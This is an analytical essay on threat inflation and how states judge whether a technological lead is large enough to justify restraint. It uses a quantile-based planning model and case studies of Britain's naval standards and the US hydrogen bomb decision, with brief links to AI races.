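# Threat inflation and the moving standard for a secure technological lead

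## How a state judges whether its lead is large enough

States and companies that compete over a dangerous technology have to decide whether to press on or to slow down and let a rival start to catch up. One option is to promise to hold back once they are safely ahead. This promise is attractive because it seems to involve no loss of security, since nobody has to slow down until it is safe. But it leaves open who decides what "safely ahead" means, and on what evidence. Governments have faced that question over battleships, bombers, missiles and warheads, and more recently over computer chips and frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

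A secure lead is an advantage over a rival that the leader itself judges large enough to let it slow down or stop. Restraint is a leader's decision to slow, limit or forgo a capability that it could build. A state that promises restraint once its lead is secure may never have to keep that promise, because it may not judge its lead secure even when every outside observer considers it large.

### The restraint rule

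Let A be the leader's own strength, E its estimate of the rival's strength, and M the required margin, which is how far ahead the leader says it must be. The promise then becomes a rule:

restrain if A − E > M.

All three quantities use the same unit, such as bombers, warheads, chip generations or months between AI models. Suppose a state has 200 missiles, believes its rival has 100 and wants a margin of 50. Its estimated lead of 100 exceeds that margin, so under the rule it should hold back.

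The judgment that a lead is large enough can change even if the rival does nothing. If analysts raise their estimate of the rival from 100 to 160, the lead drops to 40 and is no longer large enough. Sometimes analysts raise the estimate because the old one was too low, but a more pessimistic assumption can reduce the estimated lead in the same way.

Changing the measure has a less visible effect. A state that is comfortably ahead in bombers can start counting missiles, where its position may be different. The choice of measure is especially open for software. Herbert Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, points out that analysts can in principle count tanks and bombs as they leave the assembly line, but that counting copies of a cyber-weapon is meaningless because it costs nothing to copy. Lin thinks counting the people who write such weapons is little better, because the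 skill of the best few matters far more than the headcount.

The leader can also raise the margin it requires, say from 50 to 120, without changing the estimate or the measure. The right margin depends on how much a lead is worth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a formal model of states racing to field a dangerous military technology. It defines a race as more decisive when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In a highly decisive race, a leader could argue equally well that a small lead is already enough or that it must never let its lead shrink.

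Some experimental evidence supports the idea that position in a race affects caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in a stylised contest, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits the first half of the promise, that a competitor who is behind will not hold back. It gives less support to the second half, because being less willing to take risks when ahead falls short of deciding to stop. And if being behind makes players reckless, a leader who wrongly believes that it is behind may well behave the same way.

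### Threat inflation and honest error

Critics often allege threat inflation when an estimate turns out too high, but an analyst can overestimate a rival in good faith.

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the scope and urgency "that a disinterested analysis would justify". They concede that many scholars find the definition imperfect. Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, gives something closer to a checklist. He sets inflation apart from "ordinary conservatism" by any one of four marks:

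- claims outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a consistent run of worst-case claims on questions that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard for evidence, which favours the alarming reading;
- circular argument, as when officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as proof of his weapons and the weapons as proof of his intentions.

The second mark works because honest mistakes on unrelated questions should fall in both directions. If each of five independent estimates is as likely to err high as low, all five will err high only about one time in 32. Kaufmann judged that the Bush administration's case against Iraq showed all four marks, and he blamed senior officials who selected among intelligence assessments, not the agencies' own mistakes.

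Brett Rosenberg's *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (2025) defines inflation more narrowly, as knowingly exaggerating a threat in order to persuade. She calls it "threat emphasis" when a politician sincerely believes that a threat is enormous and plays on fear to make the public see it, and misperception when the politician has misjudged the threat. She admits that inflation and emphasis are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker believed. That is a serious drawback for historical work, since people rarely write down that they are exaggerating. Kaufmann's criteria concern the claim and how it was handled, which leave written records. Threat inflation, then, means presenting a rival's capability or intent as greater than the available evidence supports, while an honest overestimate is an error.

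Realists in international relations, who stress that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, doubt that anyone can apply even this test. Thrall and Cramer report the realist view that most apparent threat inflation is disagreement about how much weight to give the worst case, and that people usually cannot tell at the time which estimates are implausible. The objection has force against judgments made in hindsight, but less when several agencies recorded different estimates from the same evidence, because the range of those estimates shows what informed people found believable at the time.

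### What an intelligence estimate contains

For the United States, the best source of such records is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the country's intelligence agencies. Richard Best's report for Congress, *Intelligence Estimates* (2010), explains that officials circulate terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, all the agencies negotiate over the text, and their heads then formally consider it. An agency that disagrees can enter its own view, often in a footnote. According to an internal review of the intelligence on Iraq, which Best quotes, NIEs rarely contain new analysis and customers "have often used them to promote their own agendas".

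An NIE covers only foreign developments. Best notes that it is not a net assessment, which compares American and foreign strength. In the restraint rule, an NIE supplies E. Someone else has to do the subtraction and choose M, and that person's reasoning may not appear in any intelligence document.

Estimates also combine judgements of a rival's capability, or what it is able to do, with judgements of its intent, or what it would like to do. Lin observes that intent can change faster than capability, and that judgements about it are usually less certain, especially where a build-up of capability takes years. Intelligence doctrine allows for this difference. The CIA journal article *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* describes the end product of an estimate as the enemy's capabilities and, where the information permits, how likely the enemy is to use each of them. In practice, however, Raymond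 Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of the American effort on the Soviet Union during the Cold War went into capabilities, while analysts more often assumed Soviet intentions than examined them.

A forecast of what a rival could build is nearly always higher than a forecast of what it will build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* attributes most of the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, to confusion between the two.

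### Why an unbiased planner aims high

Even a planner with honest intelligence and no stake in the answer must pick a single figure, q, for the rival's strength and size the country's forces against it. If the rival's true strength is above q, the country has too few forces and loses Cu for each unit of shortfall. If it is below q, the country has bought too much and loses Co for each surplus unit. F(q) is the probability that the rival's true strength is no higher than q.

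Consider raising q by one unit. With probability 1 − F(q) the country needed that unit, and the planner has saved Cu. With probability F(q) it did not, and the planner has wasted Co. Raising q pays for as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected waste, so the planner should stop where

Cu × (1 − F(q)) = Co × F(q), which gives F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

The best planning figure is therefore the quantile of the estimate with a share Cu/(Cu+Co) of the probability below it. Economists call this choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before knowing how many people will want one. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) states the same solution in terms of shortage and excess costs. The mathematics appears to go back to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1888 asked how much cash a bank should keep against withdrawals.

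The planner settles on the median only when the two costs are equal. Cold War estimators did not think they were. Garthoff summarises their reasoning that an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would, they believed, "only bring over insurance". In other words, they judged the cost of underestimating (Cu) to be much larger than the cost of overestimating (Co). That judgement leads directly to worst-case planning, or sizing one's own forces against the high end of what a rival might have. Worst-case planning was also open policy in the 1960s. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), the American Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case".

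For example, a state might have a median estimate of 100 for a rival's force, with a lognormal spread. A lognormal distribution suits estimates that can be wrong by factors, such as half or double, and cannot fall below zero. The parameter sigma sets its width. With a sigma of 0.8, four-fifths of the probability lies between 36 and 279, and with a sigma of 0.4, it lies between 60 and 167. The planning figure is 100 × exp(sigma × z), where z is the point on the standard bell curve that matches the chosen quantile, about 1.28 for a quantile of 0.9.

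| Cost of under- to overestimating | Quantile | Planning figure, sigma 0.8 | Planning figure, sigma 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| 3:1 | 0.75 | 172 | 131 |
| 9:1 | 0.90 | 279 | 167 |
| 99:1 | 0.99 | 643 | 254 |

At a cost ratio of 9:1, an honest planner with poor information prepares for 279, nearly three times the median. (The most likely value is about 53, which is below the median.) With better information and the same median, the planner prepares for 167. Under the restraint rule with a required margin of 50, the leader holds back only if it has more than 329 units of its own in the first case and more than 217 in the second.

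A planner who prepares for the median estimate of what a rival has will be underprepared half the time. Preparing for the 90th-percentile estimate, 279, reduces that to one time in ten, and doing so is not threat inflation. It becomes threat inflation when someone tells a legislature that the rival has 279, or probably does.

The hedge can also be applied twice, once by the analyst and once by the planner. Garthoff thinks policymakers should choose between the likely threat and the dangerous one, but he says that intelligence officers sometimes made the choice for them by leaning towards the worst plausible case. Lin adds that policymakers tend to find assessments with large uncertainties useless, which gives analysts a reason to play the uncertainty down. If an analyst presents 279 as the central estimate, and a planner who still assumes a sigma of 0.8 applies the 9:1 rule to it, the planning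 figure becomes 777.

Lin describes a further distortion, in which analysts tend to compare their own side's average performance with an adversary that has every weapon it might have, all working perfectly. Two evenly matched states will then each believe they are behind. In the example, two states with 100 units each, both planning at 9:1 with poor information, would each see a deficit of 179 units.

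### What happens when the rival reacts

The formula treats the rival's strength as fixed but unknown. A newsvendor can make that assumption about demand because customers do not want more papers when they see a bigger pile, but military rivals respond to each other's arsenals. If a state builds against 279 when its rival has 100, the rival may see the build-up as preparation for attack and expand in turn. Rosenberg argues that alarming rhetoric, as well as weapons, can feed this security dilemma.

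Garthoff found that American estimators almost always took Soviet forces as given and overlooked the possibility that their own estimates, by influencing American policy, were helping to shape the threat they were measuring. He attributes this partly to their habit of seeing Soviet aims as offensive. The division of labour that Best describes probably contributed too, since intelligence agencies traditionally did not cover American plans in detail. However, McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* warned that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, and that planning should take this interaction into account.

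Overestimating a rival wastes money on surplus weapons and can also provoke the rival into building more. If the true loss from each surplus unit is three times what the planner assumed, the ratio of shortfall loss to surplus loss drops from 9:1 to 3:1, and the planning figure in the poor-information case falls from 279 to 172. Even this correction understates the problem, because the whole distribution of the rival's possible strength shifts as the rival builds. Two states that each insist on having 2.79 times the other's actual force can never both be satisfied, however much they spend.

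Better information does not fully solve the problem either. A state that learns more about its rival may discover that the two are far apart and compete less, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also finds an opposing effect on risk. Two states that discover they are nearly level might plausibly compete harder. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms advancing a technology that grows more dangerous as it develops. In that model, delay in observing a rival can keep a race going indefinitely, or push it for a time past the point at which fully informed firms would have stopped. Doubts about whether the rival is rational are even more damaging than delay.

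Two of the formula's other assumptions are doubtful in defence planning. It treats every unit of shortfall as equally harmful, although a small shortfall in missiles may be harmless and a large one fatal. It also assumes that the distribution F is known. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) covers the more realistic case in which the seller must infer demand from past observations. A defence ministry seldom has comparable data for predicting a rival's future forces, so its distribution comes from the judgement of officials, some of whom work for organisations with an interest in the result.

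### Three explanations and the evidence against them

A leading state may keep judging its lead too small because its intelligence is uncertain, because the people who make the estimates have bureaucratic interests in the result, or because it plans for the worst case. All three raise the estimate of how large a lead the state needs, so a high estimate alone does not show which of them caused it.

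If uncertain intelligence leads a state to demand a larger lead, its estimates should err in both directions, and its demands should ease once the intelligence improves. Garthoff's survey of the 1950s gives the first prediction some support. American agencies overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine force and underestimated Soviet medium bombers, among other errors in both directions. But he adds that these errors had no important influence on policy, and that the two that did, about heavy bombers and long-range missiles, were both overestimates. This suggests that alarming errors influenced policy more than reassuring ones. A rival may also encourage overestimates, since the Arms Control Association notes that potential enemies usually have a reason to exaggerate their own strength. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a required margin that stays the same or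 grows after good information arrives.

The case for bureaucratic interest starts from Rosenberg's argument that officials can themselves suffer much more for putting too few resources into a threat than for putting in too many. An official may therefore weigh the two errors at 9:1 when their harm to the country is 3:1, which in the example adds 107 units to the planning figure without anyone lying. But overestimating a threat can also hurt politicians. Best recounts that in 1990 intelligence assessments predicted a Gulf war of at least six months with many casualties, that several senators voted against the war largely for that reason, and that some of them lost considerable support at home when it ended quickly. One can test the bureaucratic explanation by comparing agencies that read the same evidence. It fails if agencies with no weapons to buy produce figures as high as those with a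 programme at stake, or if an agency lowers its estimate at the expense of its own budget.

Worst-case planning should be the easiest of the three explanations to document, because a planner who does it openly will record a probable estimate and a higher one, and give a reason for choosing the higher. The explanation is less convincing if officials misrepresented the high estimate as the likely one, which is closer to threat inflation, or if they kept asking for more when their forces were already sufficient for the high estimate.

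The formula gives another way to tell the causes apart. The planning figure rises above the median only when the spread of estimates is wide and underestimating the rival would do more harm than overestimating it; otherwise it falls back to the median. Uncertain intelligence and worst-case planning therefore both have less effect as the spread narrows. President Lyndon Johnson thought he had seen this happen. In 1967, in remarks that Best reproduces, he said satellite photographs had shown American guesses about Soviet missiles to be "way off", and that the country had been building things it did not need. If a government can count its rival's missiles from orbit and still finds its lead too small, the cause must be an agency's interest, a new measure of the lead or a larger required margin.

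## Britain's naval standards, 1889–1922

British governments gave Parliament a numerical standard for how far ahead their navy had to be, so changes in the required margin are easier to follow than in most countries. Britain had the largest navy in the world for nearly the whole period. It changed its standard several times, and each version left open which ships and which countries' navies should count.

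### The two-power standard

In 1889 Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act, a programme of new warships. The resolution behind it allowed spending of up to £21.5 million, according to *Naval Defence* in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In an answer printed in Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*, Lord George Hamilton, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister), said the aim was for the navy to equal "a combination of any two Navies abroad" in fighting power by 1894. In the restraint rule, E was now the sum of two rival fleets, and M was zero.

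Ministers had been describing the navy as strong. According to Hansard, one critic reminded the House that two years earlier Hamilton had boasted of a fleet stronger than any sovereign had ever seen in peacetime. Another member quoted the Senior Naval Lord, Sir Arthur Hood, as saying that the navy was readier for war than at any time in 20 years. A third then asked whether Hood had not also called for a large increase to restore the navy's relative strength of 1874. The two statements attributed to Hood are compatible, since a fleet can improve every year while its rivals improve faster.

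The standard also had a lasting cost. An opponent of the programme calculated, in a speech recorded in Hansard, that it would raise the fleet's value in 1895 from £39.5 million to £49.5 million. A more valuable fleet loses more value each year, so the country would have to keep spending more to maintain that value.

Hamilton's standard had referred to any two navies, but in December 1893 a speaker in Hansard described it as equality with the two next strongest navies "in Europe", naming France and Russia. The difference hardly mattered while those two were also the next strongest in the world. But Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904, Japan destroyed most of Russia's fleet in 1905, and the German and American navies were growing fast. Read literally, Hamilton's standard now required Britain to build against the United States, which few ministers regarded as a likely enemy.

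The Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, raised the margin in November 1908 by accepting a definition of 10 per cent above the two next strongest powers combined. Four months later, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909), he said the proper comparison was between Britain's total strength for defence and the strength of any two other fleets "for aggressive purposes". On that test, a fleet that had to cross the Atlantic would presumably count for less.

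### How the 1909 scare began

Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in 1906. The ship carried a uniform battery of heavy guns and outclassed every earlier battleship. Navies soon compared their strength by counting "dreadnoughts", usually including the fast, lightly armoured battlecruisers. Reginald McKenna, First Lord from 1908, adopted this measure even though Britain had about 50 battleships fit for the line of battle and 35 armoured cruisers. He argued that the older ships would now be useful for less time, and that Britain could not man them all as new ones arrived. This argument was sensible for the long run, but McKenna also said that many of the older ships would fight well "for many years to come", yet he left them out of his comparison for 1912.

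The Liberal government had recently slowed dreadnought building, partly to encourage arms reductions at the Hague peace conference of 1907. Its predecessor had planned four dreadnoughts a year, but the Liberals began three a year for two years, then two. Germany refused to discuss any reduction. "We failed", McKenna told the Commons in March 1909. He said that Germany had gone from almost no building slips large enough for a dreadnought to 14 in two years. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, said that Germany had used Britain's pause to build up its shipyards.

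The naval historian Matthew Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, reconstructs what the Admiralty knew. From 1905 Britain's naval attachés in Berlin reported that German yards and the gun shops of the armaments firm Krupp were expanding. By July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, thought Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty had recently put Britain's own maximum at six. These reports caused little alarm as long as Germany kept to the building timetable in its published navy laws.

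In late July 1908, rumours spread in Berlin that Germany would begin some ships early. The attaché, Philip Dumas, later said that he had reported this in London and explained that a slump had left the yards short of work. In August Admiral Sir John Fisher, the First Sea Lord (the navy's professional head), passed on the rumour with much the same explanation. In October a Berlin newspaper reported that the government had already assigned two battleships due for award after April 1909. The new attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed this and added in November that builders were collecting material.

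In January 1909 the Sea Lords, the naval officers on the Admiralty's board, signed a statement that the acceleration in German shipbuilding was real, and made it known that they would resign together if ministers ignored them. The Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson of Vickers, a British armaments firm, for corroboration. In Hamburg he found no additional warship on the slipways but saw material for one. A shipyard in Danzig refused to admit him, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work on a battleship's keel had begun.

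Dawson's employer stood to profit from a larger British programme. So did H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, who had warned the government about Krupp since 1906. The Admiralty was wary of Mulliner, and Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, wrote in a 1906 minute that he wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Seligmann suggests that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because he was a former naval officer, but Dawson was not disinterested either. Heath's reports and the German press are better evidence that the early orders were real.

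### The forecasts and the result

McKenna presented his estimates on 16 March 1909. A year earlier the government had expected Britain to have 12 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1911 and Germany at most nine. McKenna now expected Germany to have 13 during 1911, and perhaps 17 by April 1912. He asked for four ships at once and for power to order four more if Germany accelerated its building. Balfour replied that Germany might lay down eight ships in 1909, as he believed it had in 1908, and perhaps four more in April 1910.

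| Forecast for about 1 April 1912 | German dreadnoughts | British dreadnoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Asquith's "certainty" | 13 | 16, or 20 with the extra four |
| McKenna, if Germany accelerated | 17 | 20 |
| Balfour, if Germany began eight in 1909 | 21 | 20 |
| Balfour, if it began four more in April 1910 | 25 | 20 |
| German ships actually completed, according to Seligmann | 10 | – |

Balfour said that the issue was now a "one-power standard" rather than the two-power standard. The opposition and much of the press took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1909) reminded readers that only sixteen months earlier Fisher had told the public to "sleep quiet in your beds". In the same issue, The Spectator (1909) called the government's forecasts "so confused and so tentative" that it would not go into them.

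The Admiralty first asked for six ships, but in the cabinet David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill argued for only four. In July McKenna announced that Britain would build the extra four as well, making eight in total. By then he could also point to dreadnought programmes in Italy and Austria-Hungary.

Germany's ten completed ships were three fewer than the number Asquith had called certain. Germany did place orders early. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, its navy minister, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts the previous autumn. He said he had done so to get a better price, and that he expected delivery 36 months after April 1909. A year later, McKenna read out the official completion date for both ships, 8 April 1912 (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1910), and neither entered service early.

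McKenna's information about the previous year's four German ships was also wrong. In 1909 he had brought forward their expected completion from February 1911 to the autumn of 1910, but the official German dates he gave in 1910 ran from June to August 1911. Even the February forecast, which Asquith had by then described as rather sanguine, had been too pessimistic.

British spending still rose as these dates became known. McKenna's 1909 estimates came to £35.1 million, and those he introduced in March 1910 to £40.6 million, according to Hansard (1910).

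### Was the alarm reasonable?

Lloyd George dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". Some historians have been nearly as sceptical. Seligmann quotes A. J. A. Morris, who thought the fears rested on "assumption and suspicion", and Nicholas Lambert, who argues more generally that the Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany for political and budgetary advantage.

Seligmann argues that the officials believed what they said. Asquith had appointed McKenna to restrain naval spending, and McKenna risked his career by reversing himself. Fisher had accepted cuts for years. Naval intelligence still treated the early contracts as fact in a 1913 internal publication. The Fourth Sea Lord wrote privately to a former colleague that the Admiralty calculated Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912, and possibly 21. Ministers therefore gave Parliament a lower central estimate than the admirals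 used among themselves, whereas threat inflation would have meant giving a higher one. Bureaucratic interest is a more plausible motive for the junior Sea Lords, who had pressed for more money in 1907, before anyone had reported an acceleration.

The Admiralty's mistake was to infer from Germany's early orders that the ships would be finished early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to finish a large ship. The Admiralty knew how well equipped the yards were, but its surviving papers contain little sign that it knew about the German navy's slow procurement system or late deliveries of armour plate. Seligmann concludes that the Admiralty consistently put the worst interpretation on its information, and he thinks it probably did so out of prudence. After Germany secretly departed from its timetable, its assurances carried less weight, and Fisher wrote that "we must have a large margin against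 lying".

That defence is convincing for the extra four ships as McKenna first proposed them, since he openly described 17 as a contingency and asked only for the power to respond, which was worst-case planning. It is less convincing for the decision to build them all. Germany had formally told Britain that it would not accelerate, and according to a question in Hansard's *House of Commons* (August 1909), it had declared that it would not have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. Dumas had also offered an innocent explanation at the start.

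Asquith did not think that British restraint would have slowed Germany. The German government had told him it would carry out its programme whether Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts or none. If that was true, Britain's extra ships were a waste of money but did not provoke a German response, and its earlier restraint had achieved nothing.

### Sixty per cent over Germany

In March 1912 Churchill, now First Lord, told the Commons that in recent years the Admiralty had been building to a different standard, which was to have 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. That standard assumed Germany would keep to its existing navy law. If Germany built more than the law provided for, he said, Britain would lay down two ships for each extra German one. He also warned that 60 per cent might not be enough after four or five years, because Britain's large stock of older battleships was losing its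 value.

Britain was now measuring itself against one country instead of two, but whether this lowered the standard depends on which two countries the old one had covered. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts and the United States had six, while no other European power had completed any. A 60 per cent lead over Germany required 16 British ships. Equality with Germany and the United States together also required 16, and Asquith's additional 10 per cent would have raised that to 18. If the old standard covered only Europe, as the speaker in 1893 had assumed, equality required ten, and the new standard was much higher.

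The standard was therefore mainly a new measure, with one named rival and one type of ship. It made American building irrelevant and tied the British programme to a published German law. The 16 ships McKenna had expected without the extra four would have met the standard exactly if they had all arrived on time.

In the same speech, Churchill proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany built none of the three large ships it planned for 1913, Britain would not build the five it would otherwise need. Germany did not accept. The proposal would have slowed both sides while preserving Britain's lead, which made it less attractive to Germany.

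### The Washington Naval Treaty

The German fleet was gone by 1919, and Britain still had the largest navy. On the 1912 measure it could hardly have been more secure. But the United States had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, most of them still unfinished in 1921, and Japan was also building. In 1920 the British government adopted a one-power standard, which required only that its navy not be inferior to any other.

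The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them under construction, if Britain and Japan made large cuts too. The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited the total tonnage of these "capital ships". Article IV allowed 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 to Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. It allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each.

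Britain accepted equality because it could not afford to compete. It owed the American government more than $4 billion, and since 1919 the cabinet had told the armed services to assume that there would be no great war for ten years. This was the reverse of worst-case planning, and was done in large part to save money. Britain's 525,000 tons still exceeded the combined 490,000 allowed to Japan and France, so it met the two-power standard if the United States was left out.

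The American decision is harder to explain by weakness, since the United States had the money and shipyards to outbuild everyone. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships, and a public campaign for disarmament had strong support there. The navy's senior advisory body, the General Board, wanted to complete the 1916 programme, but Hughes overruled it. Politicians limited the fleet in response to cost and public opinion, although the officers responsible for judging its strength had not concluded that it was strong enough.

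American code-breaking helped the United States obtain a larger margin over Japan. Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. At a ratio of 10:7 the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, and at 10:6 it would be 67 per cent stronger, so Japan held out for 10:7. In late November a bureau under Herbert Yardley deciphered a telegram allowing the Japanese delegates to accept 10:6 as a last resort. Hughes insisted on 10:6, and Japan accepted it in return for a freeze on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Hughes had made his offer to stop building more than two weeks before that telegram, so the intercept cannot explain the American restraint.

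The treaty also limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. Britain, the United States and Japan were soon competing to build cruisers up to those limits.

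## The hydrogen bomb decision and the bomber gap, 1949–1957

For four years after 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a more complete lead than Britain's navy had ever held. U.S. intelligence analysts expected this monopoly to last into the 1950s. When it ended early, American leaders had to decide whether a large stock of atomic bombs still gave them a secure lead or they also needed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

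### The Soviet atomic test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, CIA analysts had repeated their judgement that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable date was mid-1953. According to the National Security Archive, they gave the mid-1953 date again in September, three days before President Harry Truman announced the test.

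In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) traces the mistake to the analysts' estimate of Soviet uranium supplies. The United States and Britain had taken control of most high-grade ore abroad, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. In 1946 the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years they narrowed their forecast to the later end of that range, further from the actual first test in 1949.

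In January 1947, reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, showed that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except to extract uranium metal, and the quantity was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a project of that size. In June 1947 they calculated that even "in the worst case" it could not have a bomb before January 1950.

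The analysts made an honest error in estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and even their worst case was too optimistic. Planning for the worst case protects a planner only if the range of the estimate is wide enough. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists had the help of espionage and knew that a bomb would work.

After the test, American intelligence went from underestimating the Soviet nuclear program to overestimating it. Garthoff writes that in August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs ready for use against the United States. The Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

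### The case for doing without the hydrogen bomb

Some scientists and officials wanted to answer the Soviet test with a hydrogen bomb, then known as "the super". It uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in heavy hydrogen. This fuel is cheap, and adding more makes the explosion larger, so the weapon's power has no natural limit.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October that all eight members present opposed the effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought it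 could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

The committee objected mainly on moral grounds. The majority wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. They cited the American lead to answer the objection that the Soviet Union might build the weapon anyway. If it did, they wrote, the "large stock of atomic bombs" would be comparably effective for retaliation.

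The committee expected a superbomb to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. This fits the usual rule that the area of blast damage grows with the two-thirds power of the energy, since 1,000 to the power of two-thirds is 100. A country with enough atomic bombs could therefore do the same damage by using more of them, which helps explain what "comparably effective" meant. The committee urged restraint only on the superbomb, and it also advised the government to study ways to make more bomb material and to develop more atomic weapons for the battlefield.

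The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) split three to two against the superbomb. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that the extra damage superbombs could do to the Soviet Union was "not significant". All five commissioners accepted that by 1956 the programme might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy. They also noted that the United States might be more vulnerable to such a weapon, because a ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft.

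### The replies and Truman's decision

Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in the minority, had urged his colleagues in early October to make an intensive effort on the super as "the way to stay ahead". By the end of November he was asking for parity, writing in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the country must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy" (Strauss, 1949). He thought a Soviet project might already be well advanced, and that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise to abstain.

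Strauss cited the "5:3:3 naval ratio" as proof that the United States had never accepted being less well armed than another country. The Washington ratio of 1922 was in fact 5:5:3, with Britain as an equal. His rule was also stricter than the naval one, which compared total tonnage. He wanted the United States to match its rival in every type of weapon, so extra atomic bombs could not make up for the lack of a hydrogen bomb.

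The physicist Edward Teller had been the weapon's leading advocate for years. In 1945 he had written to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, the United States could delay it by some years but not prevent it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, agreed that American restraint would not stop others. They wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. They listed its advantages, including more efficient use of scarce ore, but did not answer the committee's claim that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

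Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, writes in The New York Review of Books that Truman asked whether the Russians could build one. His advisers nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) reproduces his public announcement that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

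Truman asked about Soviet capability and got a correct answer. The Soviet Union had begun its own high-priority programme at about the same time, so this was not threat inflation. But the measure of the lead changed from atomic bombs, in which the United States was far ahead, to hydrogen bombs, which neither country had. Few of those involved knew enough about the atomic stockpile to argue from its size. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, and according to Bundy he never asked.

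### York's reconstruction

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later tried to work out what the United States would have lost by not pursuing the hydrogen bomb. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) assumed that the United States held back in 1950, that the Soviet Union ignored its example, and that American work on improved atomic bombs continued.

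In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion. It yielded a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), no more than a 500-kiloton atomic bomb the United States had tested the previous November. York assumed that if the United States had not begun its hydrogen bomb programme in 1950, this Soviet test would have prompted a crash programme. He thought the later programme would have taken no longer than the real one, and probably less time, because it would have had better computers and more theoretical work to draw on.

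York considered two possible dates for the first Soviet superbomb, a fusion weapon of at least a megaton (a million tons of TNT). His worst plausible case was the actual date. He thought a later date most probable, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed.

| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb | American lead |
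|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | about 1 to 3 years |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

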